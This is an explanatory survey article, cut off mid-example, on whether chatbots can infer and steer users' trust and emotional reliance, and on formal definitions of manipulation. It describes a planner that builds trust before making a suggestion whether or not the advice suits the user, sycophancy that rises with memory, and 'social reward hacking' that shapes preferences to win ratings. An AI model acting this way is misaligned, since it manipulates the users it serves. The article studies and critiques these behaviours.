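# Trust, Rapport and Emotional Reliance as User States That Conversational AI Can Steer

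## What it means to treat trust and liking as hidden states of a user

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that can converse in ordinary language over many turns. Many people use the same chatbot for weeks or months, and several chatbots store facts about a user between conversations. Over that time, the user may come to trust the chatbot, like it, or rely on it emotionally. Researchers in human-computer interaction and AI safety study whether a chatbot can detect and change these attitudes, and when changing them amounts to manipulation.

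In a hypothetical case, a teacher with £8,000 in a current account asks a chatbot what to do with it. The chatbot suggests an index fund, and she ignores the suggestion. For the next five weeks she uses the chatbot most evenings, for lesson plans, for a tax form, and to talk about her father's illness. In the sixth week she asks about the money again. The chatbot makes the same suggestion in nearly the same words, and this time she follows it. Since the advice is the same, something about her has probably changed. Several things may have, and one can change without the others.

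### Trust, rapport, reliance and emotional reliance

Trust is the user's expectation that the system is able and inclined to serve them well in what they leave to it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of why people use machines too much or too little, defines trust similarly, as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. The teacher may have come to trust the chatbot more because it got her tax form right, and she relied on it when she transferred the money.

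People can rely on a system they don't much trust because they are short of time or have no better source, and they can trust a system without bothering to use it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found a similar gap between reliance and trust among 407 people who had to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Participants read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly followed the assistant more often but did not trust it more.

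Rapport is the sense of ease, liking and mutual attention between two parties to a conversation. In *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) divided it into attentiveness, positivity and coordination, which is the feeling of being in step with someone. They proposed that positivity matters more in first meetings, coordination matters more later, and attentiveness matters throughout. They were writing about people in the same room, so their account applies to text chat only by analogy, but two of their observations are still useful. A person who displays warmth and interest without feeling either can produce real rapport in the other. Coordination is harder to fake, because it requires knowing the other person well enough to take their perspective. A chatbot with a record of five weeks of conversation has much of that knowledge.

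Emotional reliance means turning to the system for comfort or company and feeling distress or loss when it is unavailable. The teacher could talk to the chatbot about her father every night and still take her financial questions to someone else. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire for this state, including an item on whether losing the AI would feel like losing an important person. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) instead flags signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. A user who would grieve for the chatbot but sees her friends as often as before would score high on the questionnaire and might not meet OpenAI's criterion.

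Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand, so an increase in trust is not bad in itself. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, and note that trust can be more or less specific to a function. If the chatbot gives sound investment advice, the teacher was wrong to refuse it at first, and her later trust corrected the error. But if it is good at tax forms and poor at investments, her good experience with the form has misled her.

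Calibration also depends on users finding out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. People who take advice on long-term savings may not find out for years whether it was right, if they ever do.

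### How a system can estimate and plan around a hidden state

A latent user state is a property of the user, such as trust or liking, that a chatbot cannot observe directly and must infer from the user's words, and sometimes from their choices or ratings. To work with one, a designer needs two models. The transition model gives the probability that the state changes in a particular way after each chatbot action. The observation model gives the probability of each visible response, given the state.

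Both rules fit into a standard piece of mathematics, the Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ and the decision-maker takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the decision-maker receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected value of the sum

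$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the path that led there. When part of the state is hidden, the process becomes a partially observable one, or POMDP. The decision-maker then holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it with every observation.

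Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the teacher's trust is either low or high, and the chatbot starts by assigning a 20% probability to high trust. In the transition model, a correct answer about tax moves a low-trust user to high trust 25% of the time and leaves high trust unchanged. After giving such an answer, the chatbot should raise the probability of high trust to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. It then suggests the fund, and she accepts. If high-trust users accept 80% of the time and low-trust users 20%, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. But if a tax deadline that evening would have made low-trust users accept 80% of the time too, her acceptance would carry no information about trust, and the probability would stay at 40%.

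We can use the same numbers to see why a planner might build trust before it asks for anything. Suppose the system can make the suggestion only once, and the reward is 1 if she accepts and 0 otherwise. She accepts with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% if the system makes the suggestion immediately, and 44% if it waits until after the tax answer. A planner will therefore wait whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.73. Because the reward counts only acceptances, higher trust increases the expected reward whether or not the fund suits her.

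In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a planner of this type for a person and a robot arm clearing a table together, with human trust as the hidden variable. The team scored 3 points if the robot moved a wine glass safely, lost 9 if the robot broke it, and scored nothing if the person stepped in, so a person who cares only about the score should let the robot try the glass if its chance of success is above three in four. Moving a plastic bottle earned 1 point and dropping it lost none, so even a doubtful person could let the robot try. The planner therefore moved the bottles first and left the glass until its estimate of trust had risen.

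Chen and colleagues treated trust as a "compact approximation" of the whole history between person and robot. Replacing an ever-longer record with one number makes planning feasible, but it loses information about why a user trusts the system. Of two users with equal trust, one may have checked the system's answers while the other enjoyed its company, and they may respond differently to its next mistake. The study also assumed that people would not suspect the robot of deceiving them, so trust depended only on its perceived ability. With a commercial chatbot, it is also an open question whether the system serves the user's interests.

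Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to language models. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the hidden state is what the user wants done, and the reward measures whether the final answer fits it. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further in *Know You Before You Speak* by modeling the user's uncertainty, engagement and readiness to act. A user who says they have been taking a new medication for two weeks may be anxious about side effects, pleased with their progress or close to stopping, and each state calls for a different reply. The system chooses what to say partly by predicting how it will affect the user's next state.

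It is hard to check whether a model of this kind is right about a particular user. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records show what users say next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Who's in Charge?* when they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They mostly measured the potential for such harm, because the transcripts often did not show what users valued or did afterwards.

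### What history and memory add

Conversation history is the text of earlier turns, which the model rereads before each reply. Stored memory is a set of notes, often a short profile of the user, that outlasts the conversation. Both are distinct from the user's state. In Luo and colleagues' design, memory holds content, such as the teacher's preferences and her father's diagnosis, while a separate state estimate holds her present condition. History and memory improve that estimate by supplying more observations. They also change how the system behaves, and one well-documented effect is increased sycophancy.

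Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, so agreeing with a correct claim is not in itself sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea from early descriptions of models that repeat back the answer a user prefers to broader accounts of social flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

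Real chat histories have a similar effect, but it varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people and gave it to several models before asking them for personal advice. With a memory profile, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some models became more agreeable even after long synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from having any long context. Memory is also not the only cause of sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) removed stored memories in a test designed to provoke it, and the failure rate fell substantially but still averaged about 30%.

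These experiments measure how models behave, so finding out whether the teacher trusts a more agreeable chatbot more requires evidence from people.

### Limited reasoning, persuasion and manipulation

The economist Herbert Simon argued that people have limited time, memory, attention and information, so they rely on shortcuts instead of weighing every option to find the best. They often settle for the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Decision-making under such limits is known as bounded rationality. It is not stupidity, since a full analysis would often take more effort than it was worth.

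Trust is one of these shortcuts. Lee and See describe it as guiding how much people rely on a machine when it is too complex to understand fully and impractical to supervise directly. The teacher cannot audit a language model and may not be able to evaluate an index fund, so she relies on her experience with the chatbot so far. That is reasonable as long as her experience tells her something about the quality of its investment advice. But it also means the system can increase her reliance by doing anything that raises her trust, even if the advice gets no better.

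Persuasion, in the broad sense that Yazan and colleagues use, is any change of attitude that results from communication. Rational persuasion works by offering reasons and evidence that the person can assess. Manipulation, on a first, neutral description, works by a route that does not depend on the person assessing reasons well, such as false urgency or the wish to please a friend. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and particularly about whether it requires intent. Judging whether an influence distorted anything also depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the choice or state with which the influence is compared. The teacher's refusal on the first day is a poor baseline if she refused out of ignorance.

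### Socioaffective alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want or ought to want. A common approach treats a person's goals as a reward function for the system to learn, and the person's feedback as a signal of how well the system is doing. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) objects that this approach assumes goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of the system. The paper argues that human preferences instead drift over time, form partly through interaction, and are influenced by the AI itself. A long relationship therefore affects both the goals the system is trying to meet and how the user judges the system. The paper uses the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system with human goals while accounting for this mutual influence between the AI and the user's social and psychological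 life.

In their account, the user's perception of a relationship is enough, whether or not the AI has feelings. They expect memory and personalisation to strengthen that perception, because a system that recalls earlier conversations offers continuity, and one that has adapted to a single user becomes hard to replace.

The failure Kirk and colleagues fear most is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. In a Markov decision process, the user's attitude is part of the state, and the ratings depend on it. A system scored on ratings can therefore raise its score by changing the user's attitude as well as by serving her. This can happen without anyone intending it, which Kirk and colleagues think may be the most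 worrying case.

They set out three dilemmas, each tied to a basic psychological need:

- **Present and future selves (competence).** Should the system give users what they want now, or challenge them when that would serve them better later?
- **Self and system (autonomy).** How can choices remain the user's own when the relationship keeps reshaping the preferences behind them?
- **AI company and human company (relatedness).** A companion may ease loneliness, but it may also draw a person away from other people or leave them less able to handle conflict.

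On the last point, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that relationships with assistants should not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence.

Kirk and colleagues make a mostly conceptual argument, drawing on research about human relationships and reports from users of companion apps. They acknowledge that surprisingly few empirical studies have examined how AI influences preferences. Mutual influence is not wrong in itself, because good teachers and old friends also change what people want. They concede that it is still difficult to separate legitimate preference change from undue influence.

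### Four claims to test

Anyone who says that a chatbot manipulates people by steering their trust or affection is making four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **The state can be measured.** Questionnaires help here, as do models that predict a user's later answers or choices from the conversation. A measure of trust that merely recorded how often people followed advice would fail, because it could not tell trust from haste.
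2. **The system's conduct moves the state.** The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a system, including trials lasting weeks in which researchers turn a model's warmth and expressed attachment up or down. Chat logs are weaker, since people who already feel attached may seek out warmer conversations. Simulated users can show what a training method would reward, but not how real people respond.
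3. **The changed state alters later choices.** This calls for decisions as well as ratings, and for a comparison in which the advice stays the same while trust differs. The teacher's story has the first of these, but over five weeks she may also have read about index funds elsewhere.
4. **The change exploits a limit of reasoning.** No measurement settles this alone. It takes a definition of exploitation and a defensible baseline, and then evidence of what raised the trust: whether the teacher had seen the chatbot give sound advice about money, or had only found it pleasant to talk to.

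## Formal definitions: manipulation as exploiting limited rationality

Testing whether a chatbot exploits the limits of a user's reasoning requires a definition of exploitation precise enough to compute. Two groups of researchers have written such definitions for online platforms and recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, products or search results a person sees. These systems are simpler than chatbots because they choose from a fixed stock of items, and clicks and purchases are easy to count. Each definition compares what happens to the user with a baseline, which for the computer scientists is the preferences she had before the system influenced her and for the economists is the outcome she would get if the platform knew less.

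### Mirror: comparing choices with initial preferences

Platforms often judge a recommender by its click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out that this rate can rise because the system has learned what people like or because it has learned to exploit their bounded rationality. They built a simulation framework called Mirror, published in revised form in 2024, because click counts cannot distinguish between these two causes.

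Zhu and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that a click reflects what the user prefers at that moment, though her preference may depend on what else is on the screen and what she saw earlier. The second is that a recommender has manipulated a user if her preferences change during the interaction and the change brings the platform more revenue, for instance through clicks. They leave intent out of the definition because they argue that the user suffers the same harm whether or not the manipulation is intended, and that intent is hard to establish in a system whose workings nobody can inspect.

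Mirror depends on a simulated user. Its "action model", $M(u, d, D)$, gives the probability that a user with features $u$ clicks item $d$ when it appears in the list $D$. It serves as the observation model, and a transition model updates the user's features after each list. The evaluation then has four steps:

1. Show each simulated user every item alone, before any recommendations, and record the click probability. This is her initial preference for the item, $\phi(d) = M(u^0, d, \{d\})$.
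2. Collect training data with two simple strategies. One ranks items by initial preference and the other tries to get as many clicks as possible. Mixing their data in different proportions produces more and less manipulative training sets.
3. Train a recommendation algorithm on the data and let it interact with the same users.
4. Compare what the users click with what they initially preferred.

Showing an item alone removes the influence of neighbouring items and of earlier recommendations. Zhu and colleagues say they were not ready to define manipulation from all sources, so they limited their definition to these two.

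### The measures

For a list of $N$ items, the click-through rate is the average click probability:

$$CTR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(u, d_i, D)$$

The user's favourites, $F$, are the $K$ items with the highest initial preference scores. The favourite click-through ratio is the share of her clicks that go to them:

$$FCTR = \frac{\sum_{d_i \in F} M(u, d_i, D)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(u, d_i, D)}$$

If three items have click probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and only the middle one is a favourite, the click-through rate is 0.6 and the favourite ratio is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5.

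The Manipulation Score compares a ranking $D$ with an "unbiased" ranking $U$, which contains the same items in order of the user's initial preference:

$$\text{ManiScore} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{FCTR_U - FCTR_D}{FCTR_U + FCTR_D}, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{CTR_D - CTR_U}{CTR_D + CTR_U}, 0\right\}\right)$$

If ties allow several unbiased rankings, the formula uses the lowest favourite ratio and the highest click-through rate among them. The score runs from 1, meaning no manipulation, to $e^2$, or about 7.4. It rises as the favourite ratio falls and as clicks increase. (One sentence in the paper gives these directions the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

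Since the formula adds the two terms, either can raise the score without the other. A ranking that places the user's favourites low and also loses clicks scores above 1, even though it doesn't benefit the platform and so doesn't meet the paper's own test for manipulation.

For repeated recommendations, Zhu and colleagues add Preference Shift, which compares the user's ordered list of favourites at the start, $L_0$, with the list after $r$ rounds, $L_r$:

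$$PS_r = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p^{k-1}\,\frac{|L_{0,:k} \cap L_{r,:k}|}{k}$$

The fraction is the overlap between the top $k$ items of the two lists. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. A shift of 0 means the two lists are identical. If two long lists differ only in the order of their top two items, they disagree only at depth 1, and the shift is $1-p$, which is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5.

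### A worked example with a decoy

The decoy effect is a well-known case of bounded rationality. A person hesitating between a cheap option and a high-quality one becomes more likely to take the cheap one if someone adds a third option that costs more than the cheap one and is lower in quality. Few people choose this decoy, but it makes the cheap option look good by comparison.

Zhu and colleagues reproduce this with travel options. Time and price are in arbitrary units, and lower is better. The last column follows from their formula for an item shown alone.

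| Option | Time | Price | Chance of a click when shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and expensive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 52% |
| Slow and cheap | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Decoy | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% |

The fast option is the favourite, by a small margin. When the simulated user sees several options together, she chooses by regret. The regret for each option is the total amount by which it is slower or more expensive than each alternative she has looked at:

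$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\left[\max(h_i - h_j, 0) + \max(m_i - m_j, 0)\right]$$

Here $h$ is time and $m$ is price. She clicks option $i$ with probability $e^{-R_i}/(e^{-1} + \sum_j e^{-R_j})$, where the $e^{-1}$ term represents the option of clicking nothing.

If she compares only the fast and cheap options, these formulas give the fast one 39% and the cheap one 35%. If she also looks at the decoy, the fast option falls to 24% and the cheap one to 33%. The decoy adds to the fast option's regret because it costs less than the fast option, but it adds nothing to the cheap option's regret because the cheap option is both faster and cheaper than the decoy.

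The order matters because the user always looks at the top position but looks at the second only 80% of the time and the third 60%. In the figures from Zhu and colleagues' 2022 preprint, putting the favourite first gives click probabilities of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.14 down the list. The click-through rate is 0.2559 and the favourite ratio 0.4992. Putting the cheap option and its decoy at the top gives 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19, for a click-through rate of 0.2642 and a favourite ratio of 0.2415. If the favourite-first list is the unbiased ranking, the decoy list scores

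$$\exp\left(\frac{0.4992 - 0.2415}{0.4992 + 0.2415} + \frac{0.2642 - 0.2559}{0.2642 + 0.2559}\right) = \exp(0.348 + 0.016) \approx 1.44$$

Nearly all of this comes from the favourite ratio. The platform gets about 3% more clicks, while the favourite's share of clicks falls by half.

However, the definition as written counts both lists as unbiased. In both the preprint and the revised text, it requires only that click probabilities do not increase from one position to the next *within the same ranking*, and both lists (0.38, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.39, 0.21, 0.19) meet that condition. Read literally, the definition makes the decoy list its own baseline, so the list scores exactly 1. This is almost certainly a slip. In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues use an "Unbiased Oracle" that ranks items by their initial preference scores, and they call its output an unbiased ranking. The score of 1.44 depends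 on using that ranking as the baseline. The slip still shows how much the score depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline comes from behaviour that the system has already influenced, the score does not measure that influence.

### What the benchmark found

In one experiment, the simulated user was a neural network trained to imitate clicks from real web search sessions. The experiment covered 35,000 queries with ten documents each, and users saw five documents at a time. Zhu and colleagues trained three algorithms on an equal mix of data from the Unbiased Oracle and a "Greedy Oracle", which tried every order and picked the one with the most expected clicks. Two of the algorithms, DeepFM and LambdaFM, score each document separately, while the third, SetRank, considers the whole list.

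| Ranking method | Click-through rate | Favourite ratio | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Oracle | 0.196 | 0.838 | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 0.201 | 0.747 | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 0.201 | 0.719 | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 0.203 | 0.729 | 1.14 |
| Greedy Oracle | 0.232 | 0.550 | 1.38 |

SetRank predicted clicks on stored data better than the other trained algorithms, and it also got the most clicks. By the usual measures it improved on DeepFM, but a smaller share of its clicks went to documents the users had initially preferred. The differences between the trained algorithms are small, though the Greedy Oracle shows how much the order of the documents alone could influence this user.

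LambdaFM got fewer clicks and a lower favourite ratio than SetRank. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that going against users' preferences is not always effective manipulation. Their score adds its terms, so it still ranks LambdaFM as more manipulative. Multiplying the terms would fit the definition better.

As Zhu and colleagues increased the share of training data collected by the click-maximising strategy, the algorithms generally got more clicks but a lower favourite ratio. The algorithms learned this from records of what had worked, without any explicit instruction to exploit anyone.

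The experiments with repeated recommendations more closely resemble a chatbot with memory. One used click data from games released by the company NetEase and tested three types of algorithm, each with and without access to the user's recent clicks. When the training data came from a click-maximising strategy, access to recent clicks raised the click-through rate and lowered the favourite ratio for all three. For BERT4Rec, the click-through rate rose from 0.457 to 0.495, the favourite ratio fell from 0.695 to 0.611, and Preference Shift rose slightly, from 0.756 to 0.769. When most of the data came from the Unbiased Oracle, the versions without recent clicks shifted preferences more. Whether click history made the algorithms more manipulative therefore depended on how they had learned to use it.

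The Unbiased Oracle produced a Preference Shift of 0.65 in this experiment, so most of the measured change occurred without any attempt to maximise clicks. The useful figure is therefore the difference from 0.65.

In a fully synthetic experiment, each simulated user had a limited time budget, which high-quality documents used up more slowly. A "Planner Oracle" looked several steps ahead and steered users towards topics whose documents were better on average. It got fewer clicks than the Unbiased Oracle for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth onwards. Its favourite ratio was 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the Unbiased Oracle, and its Preference Shift was about eight times as large. Under Mirror's assumptions this is manipulation, since preferences changed and clicks rose. The users ended up with better documents, but Mirror cannot account for this benefit because it uses their initial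 preferences as the standard.

All of these users were simulated. In the two experiments with fitted models, Zhu and colleagues showed that models of real users' clicks can be manipulated, but they conclude that real users "can be manipulated". If such a model has learned a quirk that people do not share, an algorithm may exploit it and score as manipulative without affecting any real person.

### The glossiness model: comparing outcomes

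A platform that changes a user's behaviour may be directing her to better products, a possibility that Mirror leaves out. The economics paper *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "manipulation" only for changes that leave the user worse off, and examines when a platform with more data would make such changes.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a platform offers a user one product at a time at a price it chooses. A good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth 0, and she learns which it is only by using it. A good product never produces bad news. An ordinary bad product produces bad news at rate $\gamma$, which proves to her that it is bad. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning an attractive feature or a delayed cost hides the bad news until the gloss wears off, at rate $\rho$. Their examples include mobile games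 such as *Candy Crush* and *FarmVille*, which entice players with sophisticated graphics and often let them succeed early.

The user is a careful reasoner in most respects. She knows that glossy products exist and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let $\mu$ be her probability that the product is good, and $\lambda$ her probability that, if it is bad, it is still glossy. As long as she uses it and hears no bad news, her confidence grows:

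$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \mu(1-\mu)(1-\lambda)\gamma$$

It grows more slowly when $\lambda$ is high, because gloss might explain the silence. The platform charges $\mu$, the most she is willing to pay.

Her only mistake is not realising that the platform can tell, by studying similar users, which products were glossy at the start. She therefore learns nothing from what it chooses to offer her. In the fully rational version she does realise this, and in one equilibrium she treats any offer other than the product she already thought best as a sign of manipulation, so the platform cannot use what it knows.

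*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives formulas we can use to calculate the effect of lasting gloss. Suppose a user starts with a 50% belief that a product is good, half of all bad products are glossy, and an ordinary bad product takes a month on average to produce bad news. If gloss lasts ten months on average, a glossy product has an 82% chance of getting through three months without bad news. If it does, she then thinks it is 70% likely to be good and pays 0.70 for something worth nothing. If gloss lasts two weeks on average, that chance falls to about 10%.

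The platform's best strategy depends on how long the gloss lasts. When it lasts, the platform profits from offering glossy products even if the user initially thinks slightly less of them, because the price will rise as her confidence grows. When gloss fades quickly, she will soon stop paying for a bad product, so the platform earns more by steering her away from it. The platform gains from the same data in both cases, but the user is worse off when gloss lasts and better off when it fades quickly.

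In the baseline, the platform knows no more than the user does. The price then reflects a correct estimate of quality, so she breaks even on average. If the platform knows more and gloss lasts, she loses on average. A larger range of products increases this loss, provided there are enough products and her initial opinions of them are similar, because the platform has more chances to find a glossy one she is willing to try.

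The result is a theorem about an idealised market, and the 2023 version ends by calling for empirical work to measure how common such manipulation is. The approach's advantage over Mirror is that quality does not depend on what the user wants, so a change in her preferences can count as an improvement. The disadvantage is that someone has to know the quality, which a theoretical model can stipulate.

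The emphasis on how long bad news stays hidden fits Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback made people much less likely to follow an inaccurate assistant.

### Adding trust to the models

Neither model includes trust in the system that makes the recommendation. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, provide a general template for adding it. They describe a user with two equations:

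$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, a_t, w_t)$$

Here $x$ is the user's internal state, $a$ is what the AI system shows her, $y$ is her observable behaviour, and $w$ covers outside influences. The function $f$ is the transition model and $g$ is the observation model. A similar pair of equations describes the system, which takes the user's behaviour as input.

Their simple example is a viewer whose attention span $x_t$ fades by half at each step but recovers with the quality of the video $a_t$, so that $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + a_t$. Her watch time is quality multiplied by attention, $y_t = a_t x_t$. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then rises to 2, watch time immediately doubles to 4, then settles at 8 as attention also doubles. An experimenter who measured only the immediate response would miss half of the final level. Trust could work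 similarly, with good answers helping the user right away and also making her more receptive to later ones.

Mirror's user features can include information that the recommender cannot observe, such as current satisfaction, and its transition model can change these features after each interaction. A designer could add trust to the features, replace the list of items with a message, and the click with a decision to follow its advice.

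In the earlier made-up example, a correct tax answer raised the teacher's chance of accepting the index fund from 32% to 44%. Mirror would record 32% as her initial preference. If the chatbot's provider earned a commission on the fund, the answer would wrongly count as manipulation because it changed her preference and raised revenue. But the answer was useful to her and gave her some evidence about the chatbot's competence.

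There are also practical obstacles. Mirror scores every available item, but a chatbot has no fixed set of messages. A simulated user can be reset after each test, whereas having already considered a suggestion affects how a real person responds to it the next time. Messages also contain reasons. If the chatbot explains how fund charges reduce returns and the teacher changes her mind because she now understands this, her preferences have shifted through ordinary learning.

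The glossiness model needs a different change to cover trust in a chatbot. The model's user infers too little from the platform's choice of offer, since she never asks why it is showing her this product, whereas someone who trusts a chatbot may infer too much from its recommendation. Suppose the teacher thinks a fund is 50% likely to suit her, and believes that the chatbot recommends 80% of suitable funds and 20% of unsuitable ones. By Bayes' rule, its recommendation should raise her estimate to 80%. But if it actually recommends suitable and unsuitable funds at the same rate, the recommendation carries no information and her estimate should stay at 50%. The gloss is now on the chatbot rather than the product, so it carries over to everything the chatbot recommends.

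### The missing baseline

Mirror's baseline works because showing an item alone removes the influences Zhu and colleagues wanted to study without changing the item. A travel option has the same time and price with or without a decoy beside it. Trust is harder to remove. The teacher cannot check most of the advice herself, so much of its value to her depends on who gives it. Removing her trust in the source would also remove much of her reason to listen.

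Some recent definitions for language models do not specify this comparison. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, such as by exploiting mental shortcuts, and aims to develop metrics for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly refers to exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, often covertly. Both are close to the idea behind Mirror, although "deliberately" in the first definition reintroduces the question of intent that Zhu and colleagues set aside. But trusting a reliable adviser is also a mental shortcut. To say that a chatbot exploited that trust, one needs to know what the person would have concluded if the shortcut had worked properly.

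Measuring belief change does not solve the problem either. Like Preference Shift, it compares the user's state before and after the conversation, and a user who has learned something true will also show a change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studies how to predict changes in people's beliefs during manipulative dialogues. This is more useful for a user-state model than labeling the chatbot's words, since a manipulative message may fail to persuade anyone.

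One possible baseline for the teacher is her response on the first day, which is easy to record and corresponds directly to Mirror's initial preference. However, she already had some trust in the chatbot by then, perhaps from news stories or a friend's opinion, and it may have been too high or too low. This baseline would also count every later increase in trust as a distortion, even when the chatbot earned it by being right.

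Another possibility is to show her the same advice without saying where it came from. This would remove the effect of five weeks of friendly conversation, but also what she had learned about the chatbot's accuracy. An anonymous source isn't neutral either, because people have expectations about anonymous advice too.

A more practical comparison follows the economists' approach of changing what the system can do and keeping everything else the same. In a randomised trial of a warm and a plain chatbot that give identical advice, the plain version is the baseline, whatever level of trust people started with. This comparison does not establish which group made better decisions. If the advice is sound and the plain version puts people off, users of the warm version may be closer to the choice they would make with full information. To settle that, researchers would also have to compare users' trust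 with how reliable the advice is.

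## Training incentives: theory and simulated users

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, a planner did better by building the teacher's trust before suggesting the fund. Its designer had given it a model of trust, which most chatbots lack. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out replies and an algorithm makes those that earn more reward more likely. The reward often comes from people's ratings. Whether a chatbot would learn to steer trust or attachment from ratings alone depends on what behaviour the reward favours and what behaviour training actually produces. We can work out the first mathematically, but the second takes experiments.

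### Rewards that depend on the user's state

In an ordinary Markov decision process the reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change along with the user. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ is the set of actions open to the system, and $\Theta$ is the set of the user's "cognitive states". A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her beliefs, emotions and preferences. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score she would give a step while in state $\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and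 the next cognitive state. Both depend on the action $a_t$, so the system can influence how the user will judge it later.

Trust and attachment both fit into $\theta$. The teacher might give the same sentence about index funds a thumbs-down in her first week and a thumbs-up in her sixth. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to call a change of belief a change in what someone wants, but a thumbs-up can reflect either, and the usual methods for learning a reward from human feedback can't separate the two.

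The robot planner could keep one reward function and treat trust as part of the ordinary state because its points depended only on the glass and the bottles, so trust never affected the scoring. When the user's attitude does affect the scoring, the designer has to decide whether to use her judgement from before she changed, after she changed, or at each moment along the way, and the DR-MDP makes that choice explicit.

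### Why influence can pay

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user called Bob. At each step a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on the state he is in:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
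| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises "real-time reward", which adds up the score Bob gives at each step in whatever state he is in at the time:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

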